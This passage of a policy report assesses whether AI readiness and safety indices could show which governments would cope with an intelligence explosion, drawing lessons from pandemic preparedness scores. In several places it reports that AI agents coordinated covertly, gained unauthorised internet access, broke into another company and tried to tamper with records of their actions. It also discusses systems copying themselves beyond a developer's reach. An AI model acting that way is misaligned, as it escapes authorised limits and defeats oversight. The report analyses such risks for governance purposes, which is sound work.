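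In *Preparedness Indicators*, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff (2022) examines the purpose of the scores. In 2005 the revised International Health Regulations obliged every country to build core capacities for detecting and responding to outbreaks. By the 2012 deadline, only a fifth of countries had done so, even by their own assessments. After the Ebola epidemic, the United States pledged a billion dollars to help poor countries catch up, and the Joint External Evaluation was used to find the gaps that such money should fill. Elizabeth Cameron, who had helped launch this effort in the Obama White House, later led the Index project at NTI.

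The people behind this effort had in mind a particular kind of emergency, perhaps one like SARS in 2002–3, in which health officials detect a new disease early and contain it. The United States already had the capacities this required, and Americans had designed many of the tools for measuring them, so Lakoff finds its first place in the Index unsurprising. But COVID-19 was not contained, and countries then faced social and economic problems that the core capacities did not address. Lakoff suggests that the Index may have accurately measured "health security" as its makers defined it, but that their definition did not fit what happened.

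The Index's developers deny that they meant it to forecast outcomes, which goes further than Lakoff does. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer agree that preparedness measures are "not intended primarily to predict outcomes", and in 2020 *The value proposition of the Global Health Security Index*, by Ravi, Warmbrod and colleagues, described the Index as a way to help decision makers identify weaknesses. Yet the GHS Index website later publicised the finding that better-prepared countries had lower mortality. Developers who take credit for a score's successful forecasts cannot reasonably disown its failed ones. People will also read a ranking as a forecast whatever its makers intended. Lakoff recalls that in late February 2020 President Trump cited the United States' first-place ranking to reassure Americans that they were ready.

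All three explanations can be true at once. Faulty tests explain the early finding that prepared countries did worse. Missing leadership and a mistaken scenario probably explain part of the weakness that remained when researchers used better data.

### The argument from pandemics to AI

Suppose that a government or a research group publishes AI readiness scores, and that people take them as a sign of how each country would cope with an intelligence explosion. The pandemic experience suggests this warning:

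1. The pandemic scores mostly recorded assets and plans, such as laboratories, laws and written procedures.
2. Those scores did not reliably forecast how countries would perform.
3. AI readiness scores record the same kind of thing.
4. The causes of the failure in COVID-19 are present in AI too.
5. So nobody should trust AI readiness scores as forecasts.

Most of the Index concerned assets, rules and plans, although it also asked about exercises and rated the effectiveness of government. The exercise item recorded whether an exercise took place, not how well the participants did, which may be why it was such a poor predictor. Written plans were a slightly better predictor, with a correlation of −0.27 with mortality in the study by Ledesma and colleagues, although that figure is not adjusted for income. The first premise therefore holds if it says that the Index was "mostly" a list of assets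 and plans, and it doesn't imply that written plans are worthless.

The claim that the scores failed as forecasts is more open to challenge, because later studies partly reversed it. In the study by Boyd and colleagues, the model explained 48% of the variation in excess mortality across 128 non-island countries and territories, and five of the Index's six categories were related to lower mortality. Because the model also included income and government corruption, the 48% cannot all be attributed to the Index. The scores had no detectable relation to deaths on islands, and a similar model of countries' economic performance fitted the data poorly. The scores were also a poor guide to any single country. They therefore had some predictive value but did not forecast outcomes reliably.

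Whether AI readiness scores measure the same kind of thing depends on the scoring method. An analyst who scored Britain from public documents in December 2026 could award points for the AI Security Institute, the new Cabinet committee, the £500 million in the Budget and the bill on reporting cyber attacks. But she could not tell from those documents whether ministers would learn within two weeks that a developer's AI systems had begun to do most of the work on their successor.

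Computers can log almost everything that AI agents do, which makes it easier to measure how much of the research is automated. But the logs belong to the companies, and they don't measure how quickly a government would respond. The COVID-19 warning still applies to any score based on counting assets and plans, though not to one based on timing officials while they do the work.

The argument depends most on whether the causes of the failure also apply to AI. In AI, too, a capacity is useless until someone with authority decides to use it. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, gave an example in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, told agencies to test models for dangerous capabilities but did not say what the government should do if they found any. Preparing for the wrong scenario is, if anything,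 a greater danger in AI. Wasil points out that all pandemic threats involve biological agents, which scientists understand fairly well. AI threats range from terrorists misusing a model to systems escaping human control, and even specialists do not understand well how the models work.

AI incident counts can be distorted, as the COVID-19 death counts were. A developer that watches its agents closely will find and report more incidents than one that hardly looks, and so may appear more dangerous. Bad incident data could make a useless AI score look good, or lead people to dismiss a useful one, as happened for a time with the Index.

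The finding about public trust applies less well to AI. Governments fighting COVID-19 needed large numbers of people to stay at home, wear masks and get vaccinated, whereas halting a training run requires a few people in companies, data centres and ministries to cooperate. Trust would matter again when a government had to protect people from the effects of AI, for example if an attack took banks offline and ministers asked everyone not to withdraw their savings.

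With these qualifications, the argument is a reason not to trust an AI preparedness score until its makers have earned that trust. It doesn't suggest that countries with high scores would do badly, since even the pandemic evidence no longer supports that.

### Where AI differs from a pandemic

A government can inspect its own hospitals, laboratories and death records, but much of the data on automated AI research, as Chan and colleagues note, exists only inside the companies, and what they publish voluntarily is incomplete and uneven. The Index's analysts relied on public sources and missed capacities that nobody had documented. Analysts who scored AI preparedness the same way could miss the hazard itself. They might also need to score a government's visibility into each developer separately, because a single score would hide cases where it knows a lot about one developer and almost nothing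 about another.

Public health experts had a good reason to score nearly every country: a new virus can emerge in any of them, and a country with poor surveillance puts all the others at risk. Thomas Frieden, then head of the US Centers for Disease Control, wrote in a 2014 article quoted by Lakoff that "a threat anywhere is a threat everywhere." An intelligence explosion would most likely begin in one of a few companies in a few countries. If the governments with legal power over those companies were unprepared, high scores in 190 other countries would do little to prevent it. This concentration may not last. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only four months, but automated research on a large scale also takes computing power that few organisations have.

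Developers also create this hazard on purpose, and they can pause it. Automated research continues only while a company supplies it with chips and electricity, whereas a virus spreads on its own. The nearest thing to a pause in COVID-19 was keeping the virus out. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, a 2025 study by Boyd and others, compared five countries and territories that had an explicit policy of excluding or eliminating the virus with the other 188 in its sample. After adjustment for age, the five had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than normal in 2020 and 2021, while the others had 166.5 more. Five is a small number, and the governments that chose this policy were probably those best placed to carry it out. Still, the gap is large enough that the choice of strategy plausibly mattered more than most of what the Index counted. A pause in AI research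 may be possible wherever the authorities can reach the computers, but counting a country's assets would not show whether anyone would order one.

A pause is hard to rely on, because companies and states in a race have strong reasons to carry on. Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse the power to pause by slowing every company except a favoured one. A pause also works only while the systems remain where their developer can stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving some 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

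The hazard may also change much faster. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that extra research effort keeps yielding as much progress as estimates from past data suggest, and that nothing else slows it, so the speedup is far from certain. But at ten times today's pace, a two-year gap like the one between the Index's 2019 and 2021 editions would bring as much progress as 20 years do now. An outbreak can also grow quickly, but the measures against it change more slowly. Isolating infected people, for example, still helps in the tenth week. A method for monitoring this year's AI system might be useless on the system that replaces it a month later, and a score that gave credit for the method would then be out of date too.

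### Why comparing countries cannot validate an AI score

Researchers could check the pandemic scores, eventually, because COVID-19 struck almost every country and each government responded in its own way. No intelligence explosion has happened, so there is nothing yet to compare an AI score with. Even afterwards there might be too few independent cases. A standard approximation gives the number of cases that researchers need for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of size *r* at the usual 5% significance level:

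number of cases ≈ 3 + (2.8 ÷ arctanh *r*)²

Researchers would need about 50 cases to have a good chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the 0.39 that Ledesma and colleagues found between the Index and mortality. If the relevant cases were five frontier developers, or the five governments with the most influence over them, the true correlation would have to be about 0.96 for researchers to have the same chance. No preparedness score is likely to track outcomes that closely, so researchers would probably not learn whether the score predicts them.

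Including all 195 countries would not help much either. If the American government failed to halt a dangerous system in time, Norway and Kenya would both be affected, whatever their own scores for detecting and halting such systems. Their outcomes would differ mainly in how well each country absorbed the effects. Researchers could compare countries on how well they did this, as they did for COVID-19, but only after the harm had occurred.

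*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that the two pandemic scores agreed closely, but neither predicted reported deaths as it should have. Two AI scores could likewise agree simply because both count the same laws and institutes, so their agreement would not be a substitute for testing them against real outcomes.

Smaller, more frequent events offer a partial test. In 2020, Boyd and other researchers compared Index scores with deaths from infectious diseases in ordinary years, before COVID-19. Each extra 10 points was associated with a 4.8% lower share of national deaths from such diseases. But rich countries lose fewer people to infections anyway, so the association could simply reflect wealth. For AI, evaluators could check whether governments with higher scores find out about ordinary incidents sooner and deal with them faster. They would have to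 compare governments with similar resources, and even then, competence in small incidents might not carry over to an extreme one.

Another approach is to ask less of a score. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer argue that a preparedness measure is valid if it correctly finds gaps in capacities that are "necessary, but not sufficient" for a good outcome. Evaluators can make that case without waiting for a catastrophe, because it follows from the steps that an institution has to carry out. If a function needs every one of several steps to succeed, then:

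P(the function succeeds) ≤ P(its least likely step succeeds)

For the AI Security Institute to tell ministers within two weeks what a developer's new systems can do, the developer has to share the information, the institute's staff have to understand it, and somebody has to report the result to ministers. If there is only a 20% chance that the developer will share the information in time, the institute has at most a 20% chance of succeeding, however good its staff are. A missing capacity is therefore strong evidence that a government would fail, but a full set of capacities is much weaker evidence that it would succeed, because the list may omit something, as the Index largely omitted leadership.

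Jang and colleagues similarly suggest that pandemic deaths may fall once a few key capacities reach a working level, rather than falling a little with every extra point. Their data are consistent with this, but they did not test it directly.

This way of showing validity can fail because evaluators can be wrong about which steps are necessary. Some islands kept COVID-19 deaths low without many of the capacities that experts had listed. Evaluators therefore need to look for other ways to achieve the same result before they call a step necessary. They then need to watch the responsible officials in exercises and real incidents to find out whether they can carry it out. With so few companies and governments involved, statistical comparison isn't possible, but evaluators could test each one directly.

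## How scorecards mislead

Direct tests of this kind are still rare. Like the Global Health Security Index, most published AI readiness scores are composites that analysts usually compile from documents and statistics. Nobody designed these scores to show who would cope with an intelligence explosion.

### What the existing scores measure

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes an AI Preparedness Index for 174 economies. According to *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), the index gives equal weight to four areas: digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Typical items are internet access and investment in research. These indicate how easily an economy could adopt AI, which is why China came only 31st in the ranking NDTV reported, even though it is one of the two countries that dominate AI invention.

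The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, uses 69 indicators to rate how far each of 195 governments can "harness AI to benefit the public" (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). The indicators cover policy, governance, computing infrastructure, the use of AI in public services, the wider AI industry, and resilience to the problems AI brings.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), one of the AGILE family of indices, is closer to this report's subject. A group led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences rated 40 countries on their cyber security and AI incidents, safety institutes, laws and technical frameworks, research papers and patents, participation in international agreements and meetings, and planning for existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

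The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies instead. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, gave seven outside experts its evidence on 37 indicators. They graded nine companies from A+ to F in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Index | First place | Nearest thing to an item on automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | Singapore, 0.80 out of 1 | Investment in research of every kind |
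| Oxford Insights | United States | Preparing for new security risks as AI develops |
| AGILE safety index | United States, 76.0 out of 100 | Planning for existential risk |
| Future of Life Institute | Anthropic, C+ | Tests for dangerous capabilities, which can include AI research |

Automated AI research has no indicator of its own in the company index, and none of the three country indices lists it by name among the areas it covers. The company graders praised Anthropic's tests of how well its models do research on their own, criticised xAI for publishing no such data, and described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement". But they made these remarks while grading much broader subjects, so a reader can't tell from a C+ how much of a company's research its AI systems do.

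### How far the rankings disagree

*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares five leading country rankings and finds an average correlation of 0.47 between them. Besides the IMF's and Oxford's, the rankings are Tortoise Media's, which favours countries with a strong commercial AI sector; Stanford University's, which favours research; and the OECD's index of general digital development.

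He then added the general AGILE index of AI governance (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, 2025), which is separate from the safety index, and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which concerns human rights. The average fell to 0.33. The Inter-American Development Bank's version of the study, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), gives the same range of 33% to 47%.

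These percentages don't mean that the rankings agree 33% or 47% of the time. At correlations of that size, one score accounts for only 11% to 22% of the variation in another. Another way to see it is to pick two countries at random and ask whether two rankings put them in the same order. If the scores follow a bell curve:

P(same order) = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

Two rankings with a correlation of 0.47 would agree about which of two countries is ahead 66% of the time. With a correlation of 0.33, they would agree 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two typical rankings would therefore disagree more than a third of the time.

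The indices probably measure different qualities under similar names. If they all measured one underlying quality, and their errors were unrelated, more than half of the variation in a typical score would be error. The IMF's scores correlate at 0.93 with Oxford's, and Tortoise's at 0.88 with Stanford's, but Tortoise's have almost no relation to the OECD's (0.05). Different purposes can't fully explain the disagreement. When Levy Yeyati compared only the innovation and research parts of six indices, the average correlation was still just 0.58.

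The comparison also has weaknesses. The editions date from 2023 to 2025, the OECD's index isn't about AI, and Stanford covers 36 countries while the IMF covers well over a hundred. Levy Yeyati reports that India's rank varies by 61 places, from 4th to 65th, but the gap is smaller than it looks because the 4th place is out of 36 and the 65th is on a list several times as long. Estonia is a better example of disagreement, since it ranks 5th on the IMF's long list and 32nd of Stanford's 36. Levy Yeyati also proposes his own index, which gives him some interest in finding fault with the others. Even so, the rankings disagree so much that a government's claim to be a leader in AI readiness means little unless it names the ranking.

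Close agreement between two indices does not prove that they are right, either. A model that uses only income per person and whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean accounts for 39% of the variation in Oxford's scores and 43% of the variation in the IMF's. The two may agree partly because both reflect wealth, as the pandemic scores did. Indices can also share people and data. Zeng, whose group made the AGILE safety index, sits on the panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute, and his group copied the institute's 2024 grades into its own index.

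### Counting documents instead of performance

An analyst can find a law or a national strategy from her desk in an afternoon. Learning whether an agency can respond to an emergency requires the agency's cooperation and perhaps weeks of observation, and she would have to repeat the work in each country. Indices therefore rely heavily on documents, and a government can raise its score by publishing one.

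Argentina's score shows that a document may be weak evidence of preparedness. Zeng's group credited Argentina with a national AI safety institution, the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, but the source they cite is a government notice about new tools for fighting cybercrime. Argentina came 13th of 40, ahead of Switzerland and Israel, although it had taken part in none of the ten international agreements and meetings on the group's list.

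Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt, the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia all have a perfect 100 for "policy capacity" in Oxford's index. Policy capacity is supposed to cover designing policies, carrying them out and committing resources to them. A score of 100 more plausibly means that a government had everything the analysts looked for than that it had nothing left to improve in these areas.

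Counting documents can also produce circular findings. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* reports that countries with publicly available data on their AI governance score markedly higher on the general AGILE index, and concludes that transparency drives progress. But if analysts can credit only what they can find, countries that publish more will score higher whether or not they govern better.

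An index should record whether some documents exist, such as a law that allows an official to halt a training run. Without that law, she may be unable to halt one, however skilled her staff are.

Analysts can score performance when they can run the test themselves. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes a tracker that rates how AI models behave as autonomous agents. The ratings differed widely, with openly available models doing worst. Because the ratings depended on behavior, a company could not improve its result by publishing a policy. But running hundreds of tests on a government ministry would be much harder than running them on a model.

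### Relying on what people report about themselves

When outsiders can't observe what a scorecard measures, they have to rely on self-reporting. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* uses central governments' own survey answers to score how prepared they are to use AI. Officials who answer such surveys know which answers look good. Governments can also decline to answer, and the 2025 edition has no data for Germany or the United States because neither took part.

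The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public material, much of it from the companies, and supplements it with a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also admits that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. DeepSeek, which published little and did not answer the survey, got an F overall. That grade is weak evidence of DeepSeek's internal practices, though it may be fair for a company that won't explain them.

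Secrecy can raise or lower a country's score. Iida and colleagues think their index probably understates China's capabilities, because outsiders can see so little of what its government does. But the AGILE safety index deducts marks for recorded AI incidents, so open reporting lowers a country's score. The OECD database that Zeng's group used recorded about 22 times as many incidents worldwide in 2024 as in 2022. Wider use of AI must explain some of that rise, and greater attention probably explains some of the rest.

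Any future score of automated AI research could give companies a reason to skew their figures, which is a serious problem because the best figures come from them. For example, Anthropic's 26% figure for automated work depends on what its staff count as high-level supervision. They had little reason to skew that judgement when no score depended on it, but would have more if a regulator used the figure to decide how closely to watch the company.

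### Letting strengths offset a fatal weakness

Suppose a government must do five things to stop a dangerous training run: notice the danger, assess it, decide what to do, halt the run and confirm that it has stopped. The government scores 90 out of 100 on four of these but 10 on deciding, because no official clearly has the authority to give the order.

average = (90 + 90 + 90 + 90 + 10) ÷ 5 = 74

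A score of 74 sounds respectable. But suppose the scores are independent chances of success, so that 90 means 90%. The response works only if all five functions do:

chance of success = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.066

That is about 7%. If the chances are not independent the exact figure will differ, but the weakest function still limits it to 10%.

The average also misleads a government that wants to improve. It could perfect the four functions it already performs well, or it could bring the weak one up to 50. Both plans add 8 points to the average, but one of them does far more good:

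| | Scores | Average | Chance that all five work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 90, 90, 90, 90, 10 | 74 | 7% |
| Perfect the strong functions | 100, 100, 100, 100, 10 | 82 | 10% |
| Repair the weak function | 90, 90, 90, 90, 50 | 82 | 33% |

Published index scores are not probabilities, so nobody should multiply a country's scores in this way. An average would also be wrong if any one of the five functions were enough by itself, because the chance of success would then be above 99.9%. Some islands were closer to that case during COVID-19, when closing the border made up for weaknesses in other functions. The right way to combine scores depends on whether success requires every function or one can make up for another, and a plain average does not account for this.

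The AGILE safety index, for example, ranked China third with 72.7 out of 100, even though China seems to have earned no marks for existential risk. Governments' plans for existential risk make up 60% of the marks for that area, and Zeng's group found that no government had any. The other 40% depends on how the Future of Life Institute had graded the strategies of each country's AI companies, and China's only graded company, Zhipu AI, had an F.

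Anthropic's C+ likewise combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers control of future systems at least as capable as people. In the same report, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause development "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's overall grade was also C+ in the previous edition, so the overall grade doesn't show that anything changed. Perhaps the company improved in other ways, or other reviewers cared less about the pause.

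### Choosing the weights

Anyone who combines several ratings has to decide how much each should count, and the evidence rarely settles this. For example, suppose one hypothetical government scores 90 for its laws and 40 for its response to incidents, while another scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, the first wins by 65 to 62.5. If response counts for 60% and laws for 40%, the second wins by 63 to 60. Both sets of weights are easy to defend.

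Weighting every item equally is still a choice. According to *Data Critique*, a page on a University of California website, the 2024 edition of Oxford's index gave equal weight to every group, and to every indicator within a group. Under such a rule, an indicator's weight in the total depends on how the analysts grouped the indicators. One in a group of two counts five times as much as one in a group of ten.

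The Future of Life Institute gives its six domains equal weight too. Information sharing, with ten indicators, counts as much as existential safety, with four. Five of the information-sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Within a domain, the reviewers decide for themselves what matters most. The advantage is that an expert can mark a company down heavily for one serious failing. But the individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all the reviewers thought the company mediocre or that they disagreed.

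Small differences in score can then determine a company's rank. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies, have the same letter grade in five domains, and Alibaba Cloud has the higher grade in the sixth. Yet Z.ai ranks higher, by 0.88 to 0.87, because of fractional differences that the letter grades don't show. OpenAI's average was 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The institute's table lists this as a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, but the text of the same report lists it as a C+, which would mean no change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

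### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. An indicator usually works because it correlates with something harder to observe. Governments that take AI seriously tend to publish a strategy and also to hire specialists, so an analyst who counts strategies will at first identify many of them.

Suppose that funding or prestige depends on the score. Publishing a strategy costs £1 million and earns 10 points. A team of specialists who can assess a new AI system at any hour costs £20 million a year and also earns 10 points. Ministers who want a higher rank will publish a strategy, even if they have no interest in AI. Soon nearly every country has one, and it no longer distinguishes the serious governments from the rest.

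Levy Yeyati calls this investing "for the index" and gives several examples. Saudi Arabia's national strategy set goals of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI and the top ten in an open data index. The United Arab Emirates set up prominent AI ministries and recruited foreign experts, partly, he argues, to climb the innovation rankings. He also mentions Latin American countries that published AI strategies, often in English, to get index makers to notice them, even when they had almost no budget to carry the strategies out.

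Governments care about their ranks. Ukraine's national AI centre, the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence, cites the country's climb in Oxford's index as evidence that it is moving toward "global tech leadership" (*+14 spots in a year*, 2025). But this doesn't show that governments distort policy to improve their ranks. The Emirates had many other reasons to recruit experts, and Levy Yeyati himself describes the Latin American evidence as anecdotal. None of these cases shows a country's score rising while its real capacity stayed the same. The incentive exists and the mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect on AI scores is unknown.

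Scorecards probably mislead most on items that are easy to produce and hard to check. Anyone can publish a policy. A test of whether an agency can reach the right people at three in the morning is harder to fake, although the agency could rehearse if it knew the date. Companies face the same temptation to appear better prepared than they are. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute warned of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than their rivals' even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A good grade would make such advertising more convincing.

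### Scores that go out of date

Scorecards can be out of date because analysts need time to collect evidence, agree on ratings and publish them, and people keep using the results until the next edition. This delay matters little for a figure on broadband coverage, but much more for a judgement of whether regulators understand the most capable AI systems.

Scorecards can be out of date by the time people read them. The IMF's scores describe 2023. The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in 2026, covers the period up to September 2025, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Zeng's group published its safety index in February 2025 using company grades from 2024, so anyone who consults it now is relying on grades that are about two years old, in an index that looks newer.

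The Future of Life Institute updates its scorecard faster than most, with two editions a year. It stopped collecting evidence for its latest edition on 3 June 2026 and still listed that edition on its home page in early December. In those six months OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's figure for automated work reached 26%. One of the institute's reviewers had criticised Anthropic for its "minimal external footprint" in safety testing, but by October METR had studied the company's research from the inside. That study was not an audit of the safety tests, so the criticism may still be partly right, but nobody could tell from the June evidence.

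Updating scorecards more often would help, though less so if AI progress sped up. Scores for things that change slowly, such as who has the legal authority to halt a training run, would stay accurate for longer.

### What indices are good for

Indices still have real benefits despite these faults. They draw attention, because newspapers are more likely to report that the best company in the industry got a C+ than to report on 37 separate indicators. Publicity can also prompt companies to disclose new information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time, which put some of their practices on record. This effect may not last, since xAI, which had answered before, did not respond to the 2026 survey.

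Indices also reveal when basic measures are missing, which is the best argument for them. According to the World Economic Forum's article, their value lies in exposing gaps rather than in ranking countries. Finding that a government has no plan is easier than judging whether its plan would work. The most useful result in the AGILE safety index is that none of the 40 governments had a strategy for existential risk, not the United States' 1.4-point lead over Britain. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it assessed had run controlled experiments on how much their flagship models could help someone cause serious harm.

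The newest assessment of countries, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), takes this approach. A team that again included Zeng examined 24 countries on 22 indicators and declined to rank them. Most countries did fairly well on institutions and organisation, and worse on testing AI systems and checking that companies comply. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Officials in these countries can act on that finding. But the team used only public information, so it might have missed confidential arrangements. A gap in an index is a good reason to ask the government whether the capacity exists but is secret.

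Scorecards also allow comparison over time, provided that the method stays the same. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition of its scorecard and added two, so score changes in most domains probably reflect real changes. Both new indicators, on serious incidents and military uses of AI, are in the current harms domain, where comparisons are less reliable.

Oxford Insights changed its index much more. Earlier editions measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition addresses a broader question and has six main areas instead of three. China rose from 23rd to 8th, and Egypt and Ukraine each climbed 14 places. Some of this may be real progress, but nobody can separate it from the effect of the new method. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported China in 6th place in December,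 but in January Oxford Insights replaced that version of the 2025 edition with one that puts China 8th.

An index is a reasonable tool for finding absent laws, institutions and procedures, for pressing a government or company about a particular gap, and for tracking a single item whose definition doesn't change. The IMF's index may also help a finance ministry find out what is holding back the adoption of AI. But no existing index has been shown to forecast who would cope with an intelligence explosion. A funder who divided money by rank would reward the wrong things, and a minister who cited a high rank as proof of readiness would make the same mistake President Trump made in February 2020.

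Even when used to find gaps, an index can show only which of its listed items are missing. None of the four main indices includes a question about whether anyone in government knows how much of a developer's research AI systems are doing.

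## How much time there would be to respond

Even a government that knew exactly how much of a developer's research AI systems were doing could fail by acting too late. It has to finish four steps before the action it has in mind stops working:

time to see + time to verify + time to decide + time to act < response window

The four times on the left add up to the response time. Both sides start at the first detectable sign of the problem, even if nobody notices it then. Seeing ends when the sign reaches the people responsible for acting on it. Verifying ends when they have good grounds to think it is real and know roughly what it means. *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework* similarly distinguishes detecting a possible disease outbreak from confirming it, for example with a laboratory test. Deciding ends when someone with authority orders an action,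 and acting ends when the action takes effect. The response window closes when the action would no longer work.

Suppose a government takes two weeks to notice a problem, one to verify it, two to decide what to do and one to act. Its response time is six weeks, so it would respond in time if the window were eight weeks but not if it were five, however wise its decision. The total can be shorter if steps overlap, for instance if lawyers draft an order while experts are still checking the evidence.

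### What sets the window

The time available to respond depends on the action. For example, pausing a training run works only before the system has copied itself somewhere its developer cannot reach, and telling hospitals to fix a flaw in their software works only before attackers exploit it.

For dangers that grow with AI capabilities, the window also depends on how early the first sign comes and how fast progress is:

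response window = progress still to come before the point of no return ÷ pace of progress

If the first sign comes when AI systems are a year short of that point at today's pace of research, the window to respond is twelve months if the pace holds, six months if it doubles and about five weeks if it rises tenfold. Some windows hardly depend on the pace of research. Once agents have broken out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face, the developer may have only hours to contain them.

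Nobody can measure the distance to a point of no return in advance. Researchers have made more headway on the pace.

### The feedback loop

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. They use one company's computing power to estimate how large that workforce could become. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and in one set of tests models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would put the number between 2 million and 200 million, whereas frontier developers employ thousands. The estimate assumes that the AI systems match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

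Whether such a workforce would keep speeding up progress depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or *r*. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies software quality by 2 to the power *r*. Software quality is roughly how much developers get out of a given amount of computing power.

Under full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is exactly 1, the doubled workforce achieves the next doubling of software quality in the same time as the last, and progress holds steady. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress fades. If *r* is above 1, each takes less time and progress accelerates, until physical limits eventually push *r* back down. In the standard model:

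growth rate of software quality ∝ *A*^(λ − β), and *r* = λ ÷ β

Here *A* is software quality, λ is how strongly extra researchers speed up the work, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The table shows how long five successive doublings would take if β were 1 and the first took 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
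|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.7 | 4.5 months | 5.5 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 36 |
| *r* = 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 23 |
| *r* = 1.4 | 4.5 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 14 |

### How reliable the estimates of *r* are

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who published them in 2025 for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared the growth in published papers with the rate of software improvement in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of *r* ran from 1.2 to 1.9, which suggests acceleration. But the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval was wholly above 1 only for language models (1.07 to 3.21), and the widest of the three intervals ran from 0.38 to 2.71.

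Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a now standard component of language models that owes much to computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume it was constant. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips. That would make the true *r* lower than estimated, although leaving out improvements made after pretraining would make it higher.

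A second method gave a lower estimate of *r*, about 0.96. At OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field roughly tripled each year. The estimate compares that efficiency gain with the growth in computing power and staff, weighted by their costs.

The most damaging correction is for the computing power that experiments need. If about two-thirds of research output depends on computing power, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from spending, and its supply stays fixed, *r* falls to a third of its value. The central estimates would then be 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would slow over time. Chan and colleagues quote the uncorrected range of 1.2 to 1.9 and discuss computing power as a separate friction. That range therefore applies only if a shortage of computing power does not hold research back.

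*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. It measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points must in turn roughly double research effort, a gain of about 15% per point.

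The actual gain is estimated at about 9% per index point. This estimate is based on Anthropic's engineers, who reported that Claude made them four times as productive after the index had risen 16 points from a time when AI tools had no clear benefit. At that rate, a 4.5-point rise increases research effort by only about half, so the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because engineers were judging their own productivity. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful, so the most recent points may have been worth more. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One of them, Parker Whitfill, also worked on the estimates of *r*, so the paper and those estimates are not fully independent evidence.

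### What could slow the loop down

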